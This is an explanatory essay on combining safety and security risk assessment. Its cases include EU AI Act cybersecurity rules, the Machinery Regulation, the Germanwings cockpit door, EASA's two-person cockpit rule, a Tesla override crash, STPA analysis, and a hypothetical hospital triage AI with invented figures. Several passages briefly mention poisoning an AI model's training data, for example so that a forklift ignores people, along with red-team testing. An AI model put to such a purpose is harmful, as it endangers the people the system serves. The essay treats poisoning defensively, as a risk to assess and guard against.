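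The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to help providers comply with Article 15. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the text of the draft, has them identify the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities and threats, determine which risks are relevant, and select measures. For each of the five problems in Article 15, it sorts measures by whether they prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it or limit its consequences. It also covers testing, including red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, and tests of resistance to poisoning. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can use another, but must justify the substitution in the technical documentation.

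CEN acknowledges that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. Its draft leaves conventional security, such as protecting servers and passwords, to other standards, so a provider could follow the draft closely and still have its model stolen by someone with an old password.

The draft defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the probability of the incident. Assessors therefore still have to estimate how likely a person is to attack, which is the problem Cox described. They can reduce this problem by recording what they assume the attacker knows, which the draft includes among its topics for testing, and by checking whether a different assumption would change which measures they choose.

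Providers can't yet rely on the draft as proof of compliance. CEN's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026), lists it as not harmonised and gives 7 May 2026 as the start of its consultation. The German consultation ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The Machinery Regulation

The forklifts come under a different law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It covers industrial machines but excludes most motor vehicles, which have their own approval rules. Its definition of a safety component includes software. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but a correction changed it, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy.

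The regulation's safety requirements cover corruption, meaning tampering with or damage to software, data or hardware. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. At a plant like Oldsmar, such evidence might show whether an intruder changed a setting or an employee did so by mistake.

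A separate requirement is that control systems must be able to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This goes further than the definitions of foreseeable misuse, most of which do not mention malice. Like Article 15, the requirement refers to third parties. The rule on intentional corruption has no such limit, so that rule gives a stronger basis for expecting protection against insiders.

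The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 doesn't apply to the forklifts directly. The European Commission must instead write the Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, according to the online explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Those additions must apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The French workplace safety body EUROGIP explains that until they exist, manufacturers may use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that their machines meet the matching safety requirements.

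For about 18 months, then, forklift makers will have to protect their software from tampering, but no rule will specifically cover data poisoning. The general rules may already require much of what such a rule would. If someone could poison the model's training data so that the forklift ignored people, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that it had adequately protected safety-critical data. It would also struggle to call an attack unforeseeable if its own analysts had rated the feasibility as high.

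## One assessment for all three, and where safeguards conflict

The laser scanner on the forklifts helped against all three attacks, but some safeguards against one kind of conduct make another kind more dangerous. Others fail only when they are used together. Suppose an emergency department uses an AI triage tool to rate how urgently each new patient needs a doctor. A patient arrives every 3 minutes, and the nurse needs 2 minutes and 40 seconds to enter each patient's details.

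One team adds a prompt to confirm the patient's identity, to prevent mix-ups. A second adds a question about age, because the tool is only for adults. A third, worried about sabotage, makes the nurse log in again for every patient. Each step takes ten seconds, and each team tests its own step alone and finds that the nurse keeps up. With all three steps, the nurse needs 3 minutes and 10 seconds per patient, and by the end of an eight-hour shift about eight people are still waiting to be assessed.

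Each team had assumed that its own safeguard could use the nurse's 20 spare seconds. Separate assessments can also miss cases where a safeguard works as designed but gives someone else the means to do harm.

### The cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors. The *Final Report* (2016) on the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, by the French air accident investigator BEA, describes how one of these doors worked. Crew outside could enter a code that sounded a buzzer, and the pilots would look at a camera image and decide whether to open the door. If the pilots seemed to be unconscious, the crew could enter an emergency code that sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and then, if nobody responded, unlocked the door for five seconds. A pilot could refuse any request by moving a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five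 minutes, and could renew the lock as often as necessary.

These features make sense against a hijacker. Without the switch, someone who forced the emergency code out of a flight attendant could walk in.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Flight 9525 left the cockpit while the Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet. Within half a minute, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, the recorder picked up the buzzer for entry to the cockpit, then interphone calls, knocking and violent blows on the door. The door and the autopilot worked correctly throughout, and the aircraft hit a mountainside six and a half minutes after the buzzer, killing all 150 people on board.

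The co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms. This may affect how much people blame him, but what he did still meets the definition of sabotage, and he was an insider. On the outbound flight that morning, also while the captain was out of the cockpit, he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times. French air traffic controllers could not see that setting on their screens.

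BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." According to BEA, the people who wrote the door rules had thought about pilots losing consciousness but had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. They assumed that a terrorist attack was a greater danger than a pilot's suicide.

The investigators considered three ways to keep one pilot from locking the other out of the cockpit: a fingerprint reader, a key that pilots take with them when they leave, and a reinforced door behind the toilet so that pilots never have to leave the secure area. They decided that each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and recommended no change to the door. Their 11 recommendations concerned pilots' health and included clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality and ways to reduce the financial loss for pilots who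 can no longer fly.

### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) issued a temporary recommendation, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It recommended that airlines reassess the risk of a pilot leaving the cockpit and keep at least two authorised people there at all times, or find an equivalent measure. A flight attendant would usually come in when a pilot left. FlightGlobal reported that an EASA task force then saw no need to change door locks immediately, because it expected the second person to reduce the risk of a pilot misusing the locks.

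A flight attendant could open the door, and having someone nearby might interrupt a suicidal pilot. But the attendant may not be able to stop a determined one. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed a plane with his co-pilot beside him, killing all 44 people on board.

The rule also had critics. EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) covers answers from about 3,800 people and organisations. Because 86% of the answers came from individual pilots, the agency also analysed a weighted group of 268 that included airlines, authorities and unions. In this group, 165 said the recommendation was not effective and appropriate, 81 said it was, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security, and also named distraction and a heavier workload for cabin crew. The agency warned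 that the answers might not be representative, and they were opinions about risk rather than a record of incidents.

In July 2016, EASA relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, as DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports. Their association argued that the rule gave more people access to the cockpit and made the door open more often and more obviously, which could help an attacker. It also said the rule would leave passengers short of an attendant in an emergency. To support its case, the association compared 1,074 hijackings since 1931 with four pilot suicides.

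That comparison is weak evidence. Most of those years came before reinforced doors, and the total doesn't show how many hijackings a flight attendant in the cockpit would make possible. The airlines needed to compare the extra attacks the rule would cause with the deaths it would prevent. EASA's task force had already looked for incidents caused by cabin crew in the cockpit and knew of none, although airlines in many countries had long followed the practice.

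EASA reversed its position on 18 May 2026, when *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times. The agency cited the experience of countries with mandatory rules, such as the United States, China and Japan, and of European airlines that had kept the practice. It judged that the new risks did not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out.

In February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa A321 left the cockpit, and the first officer had a seizure almost immediately, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation*. The Express Tribune's *Lufthansa flight left pilotless for 10 minutes* (2025) reports that the captain used the emergency code after several failed attempts to get back in. The code is useful when nobody inside resists, but the Germanwings co-pilot could have cancelled it.

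| Feature | Hijacker outside | Unconscious pilot inside | Hostile pilot inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced door | Helps | Delays rescue | Prevents rescue |
| Emergency code | Adds a way in | Helps | No help, because the pilot can refuse |
| Lock switch | Helps | Little effect | Prevents rescue |
| Second person in the cockpit | May add a way in | Helps | May help |

EASA's recommendation now includes conditions that address the critics' objections. The attendant needs at least a year's experience with the airline, should not be one of the senior cabin crew, and must not sit in a pilot's seat. Airlines should keep the door open as briefly as possible and assess what happens in the cabin while the attendant is away. The recommendation is not mandatory, and an airline can leave one pilot alone if it shows that another arrangement is equally safe.

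### The override

An override lets a person take control from the automation. The driver at the roadworks needs one to steer away from the barrier. A confused driver can use the same override to defeat a working system, and so can a saboteur, without having to break anything.

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed through the wall of a house and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports the NTSB's preliminary findings, published in July. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car but requires constant supervision. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 113 km/h on a street with a limit of 48 km/h.

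AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) takes this to suggest that the software was not responsible. That is a fair conclusion about the car's speed, but the findings don't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that he said he had switched the feature on while changing the music and then passed out. Nobody touched the brake in the final minutes. Police have arrested him on a manslaughter charge, Avila's family is suing him and Tesla, and NHTSA is investigating separately.

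The right classification depends on why he pressed the accelerator, which remains unexplained. If he was unconscious, he didn't press it by choice or by mistake, and the crash belongs with medical emergencies. If he mistook the accelerator for the brake, it was a use error. If he wanted to drive fast, it was reckless driving, and it could also be misuse if he was relying on the car to keep itself on the road. Nothing in the reported findings suggests that he meant to hit the house.

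A carmaker can examine the override before it has the answer. In each of these cases, a car that had recognised the house ahead could have refused to keep accelerating. Some cars already limit acceleration when a driver floors the pedal with a wall directly ahead. Tesla is also introducing a feature that lets the software intervene during manual driving, according to the enthusiast site Teslarati in *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026).

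But software that can overrule the driver can also be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots did not regain control in time. Software in a car could stop a driver from accelerating out of the path of a lorry that the car has not detected, or from driving through a flimsy barrier to escape a fire.

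The carmaker can reduce this conflict by treating the brake and the accelerator differently. Drivers often need to brake in an emergency but seldom need full acceleration for more than a few seconds. The brake should therefore work at once and without conditions, while the car could limit a long, full press of the accelerator when a building is ahead. Even a control that only stops the machine can help a saboteur, as the activists with traffic cones found. A remote command that stops every robotaxi in a fleet at once therefore needs more protection than the stop button in a single car.

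### Analysing control instead of failures

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks for conflicts like these. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised Hollnagel's account of traditional safety work, developed it on the principle that accidents can happen without any part breaking. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), she and John Thomas describe four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
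2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

A controller is whoever or whatever gives the commands, so it can be a pilot, a manager or a piece of software. For the cockpit door, the loss is the death of people on board, and one hazard is an aircraft without anyone able and willing to fly it safely. The pilot is a controller, and locking the door is a control action. STPA has the analyst consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

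| Way of being unsafe | Locking the cockpit door |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The pilot leaves the keypad active while a hijacker enters the emergency code |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The pilot locks out a colleague who needs to stop a descent |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot locks the door when the hijacker is already inside |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The lock lapses after five minutes with the hijacker still outside |

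The second row describes the Germanwings crash, and the analyst can write it without imagining a suicidal pilot. A pilot who was confused by a lack of oxygen, or who mistook the captain for an intruder, might act the same way. The analyst considers motives only at the fourth step, when looking for reasons.

William Young and Leveson extended the method to security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). Their version, STPA-Sec, starts from the same losses and control structure, but analysts also look for ways somebody could deliberately cause an unsafe control action. An intruder might show the pilot a false camera image, for example. Young and Leveson want defenders to concentrate more on the dangerous states a system can get into, which they can control, than on predicting who will attack. This avoids some of the guesswork about threats that Cox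 criticised.

Knowing about the crash makes it easy to put the right row in the table. An analyst in 2002 might have written the same row and then dismissed it as too unlikely to justify weakening the door. STPA can reveal a conflict to the designers, but they still have to decide how much protection against hijackers to give up.

### Combining safety and security work

Many companies have separate safety and security departments with their own standards. IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, gives guidance on using the safety standard IEC 61508, which includes the risk graph, together with the security series IEC 62443 for industrial control systems. Its principles are that security measures should protect safety functions from attack, that safety measures should not weaken security, and that the two should be compatible. Safety engineers can then do their own analysis, assuming that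 effective security surrounds the system.

This division of labour is practical, since few engineers are experts in both subjects. But the assumption is least reliable for insiders, who are already inside the protected area. The cockpit door would probably have passed under the first principle, because it kept attackers away from the controls. The third principle should have led somebody to ask how the lock would affect a captain trying to return. The report is guidance, so a company can conform to IEC 61508 without following it.

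In aviation, EASA's *Interconnected Safety and Security Risk Management* recommends that safety and security departments share tools, including a risk register, a hazard log and a "bowtie" diagram. A bowtie has a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards drawn across the lines between them. If both departments use the same diagram, a reinforced door appears on the left because it keeps hijackers out, and again on the right because it can block rescuers.

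People in the industry told the researchers that organisations use terms and risk matrices differently, and that secrecy can prevent them from sharing information. Secrecy is the harder problem to fix with a better diagram. A security department may have good reasons not to tell a safety engineer how somebody could defeat a lock, but without that information the engineer cannot judge how often the lock will fail.

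Few studies have tested whether methods like STPA find more problems than older ones. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. In FMEA, or failure mode and effects analysis, analysts go through a system's parts and work out how each could fail. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students use STPA, FMEA and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use, but the methods differed significantly in effectiveness and efficiency.

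Neither study can establish that a method prevents accidents. Students are not experienced analysts, and a case study of one system depends heavily on who does the analysis. Counting the hazards each method finds also gives a trivial hazard the same weight as a fatal one. *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, 2016) reports limitations of the security extension and proposes changes to improve its handling of security. A more useful trial would give teams of practitioners a system with known conflicts, such as the door, without telling them what had gone wrong, and count how many teams found the conflicts.

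### The triage tool from start to finish

The AI Act treats emergency triage systems as high-risk, so the provider of the hospital's tool will have to assess foreseeable misuse under Article 9 and attacks under Article 15. An STPA-style analysis can start both assessments from the same hazard, an urgent patient waiting with a low rating. The controllers are the nurse, the tool, and the technician who maintains its settings.

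Each kind of conduct can affect this hazard, and each needs its own measure and its own evidence:

| Conduct | Scenario | Main measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled handling | The tool rates a heart attack as routine, but the nurse sees that the man is grey and sweating and raises his rating | Let the nurse raise a rating at once | Share of planted errors that nurses catch |
| Use error | The nurse enters one patient's pulse in another's record | Show the name and date of birth beside each entry | Human error probability |
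| Misuse | On busy nights, staff run children through a tool for adults | Make the tool reject patients under 16 | Share of use that involves children, and the added risk |
| Sabotage | A resentful technician changes the settings so that chest pain counts for less | Have a second person approve changes to the settings | Feasibility of the attack and the most harm one person could do |

The measures affect one another. If the tool rejects children, a nurse with a full waiting room may enter a false age to get a rating. The misuse would continue, and the false age would stay in the record. The hospital should therefore give nurses a quick way to rate children without the tool, and check for a sudden rise in patients recorded as 16.

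The safeguards conflict most over changes to a patient's rating. Suppose the department sees 3,000 urgent patients a year, and the tool rates 150 of them too low. Nurses correct 120 of those ratings, so 30 patients wait too long. Nurses also lower the ratings of 20 urgent patients whom the tool had rated correctly. An insider, or an outsider with a stolen password, could lower ratings on purpose.

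The hospital considers requiring a second nurse to approve every change. This makes mistakes less likely and sabotage harder. But at night there may be no colleague free, and some nurses will hesitate to disturb one over a suspicion. Suppose they now correct only 90 of the tool's 150 errors. The second approval then helps with use error and sabotage but harms skilled handling:

| Who can change a rating | Tool's errors that nurses miss | Correct ratings that nurses lower | Urgent patients who wait too long | Could one insider lower ratings unnoticed? |
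|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse | 30 | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| Two nurses for every change | 60 | 5 | 65 | Not easily |
| One to raise, two to lower | 30 | 5 | 35 | Not easily |

The second arrangement would pass an assessment of mistaken changes alone, because these fall from 20 to five, and it would also pass an assessment of sabotage. But an additional 15 urgent patients a year would wait too long, compared with having one nurse decide.

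The third arrangement is better because wrongly raising a rating is usually safer than wrongly lowering one. But a saboteur could still raise hundreds of ratings, so that urgent patients would wait behind less urgent ones. An alert when far more patients than usual have the top rating would limit the damage without slowing ordinary corrections. The hospital would have to set the threshold high enough that the alert doesn't go off in a real disaster, when many patients do need the top rating.

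All these numbers are invented. The choice depends most on how many corrections nurses would abandon if they had to involve a colleague. The hospital can measure that by trying the rule for a few weeks with realistic practice cases. It should also time the nurse's whole task with every safeguard switched on, because the three teams at the start of this example each tested only its own safeguard.

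### Why not a single number?

The table adds missed errors to wrongly lowered ratings. This is reasonable because both make urgent patients wait too long, and the hospital can count both. Sabotage has its own column because the hospital has no comparable count of it.

Suppose an attack through the settings would delay 500 urgent patients before anyone noticed. One expert expects such an attack once in 100 years and another expects it once in five. The expected harm is five delayed patients a year by the first estimate and 100 by the second, so adding the 35 in the table gives 40 or 135. The total would mostly depend on the choice of expert, and a reader who saw only the total would not know this. The attack rate may also change in response to the safeguards, whereas the rate of mistakes did not.

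An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. The department can cope with thirty-five delayed patients over a year and learn from the delays. An attack that delayed five hundred at once could overwhelm it, even if such attacks are so rare that they delay fewer patients per year on average.

Supporters of a single number can fairly reply that the hospital has one budget. If it spends money on approvals for settings instead of on more nurses, it has implicitly decided how much each risk matters, and listing the risks separately only hides that decision. Supporters can also report a range instead of one figure and give extra weight to disasters. Those who regard every probability as a statement of what the assessor knows, as Ezell and colleagues did, see no reason in principle to exclude attacks.

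They are right that someone has to compare the risks, but this doesn't always require adding them up. The hospital can calculate how often attacks would have to happen to change its decision. Suppose a saboteur who raised hundreds of ratings would delay 100 urgent patients before the alert brought help. Requiring two nurses to approve each raised rating would prevent this, but delay 30 more patients every year than the third arrangement does. The extra approval is worthwhile only if such attacks would otherwise happen at least 0.3 times a year, or about once every three years and four months.

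As with the two warehouses, experts don't have to agree on the odds, as long as all their estimates fall on the same side of that threshold. The calculation works because it compares delayed patients with delayed patients. If the attack exposed medical records instead, the hospital would have to decide how many leaked files are as bad as one delayed patient. The supporters' reply is strongest here, because the hospital has to make that judgement itself, whatever method of analysis it uses. It should state the number openly and test whether one ten times higher or lower would lead to a different choice.
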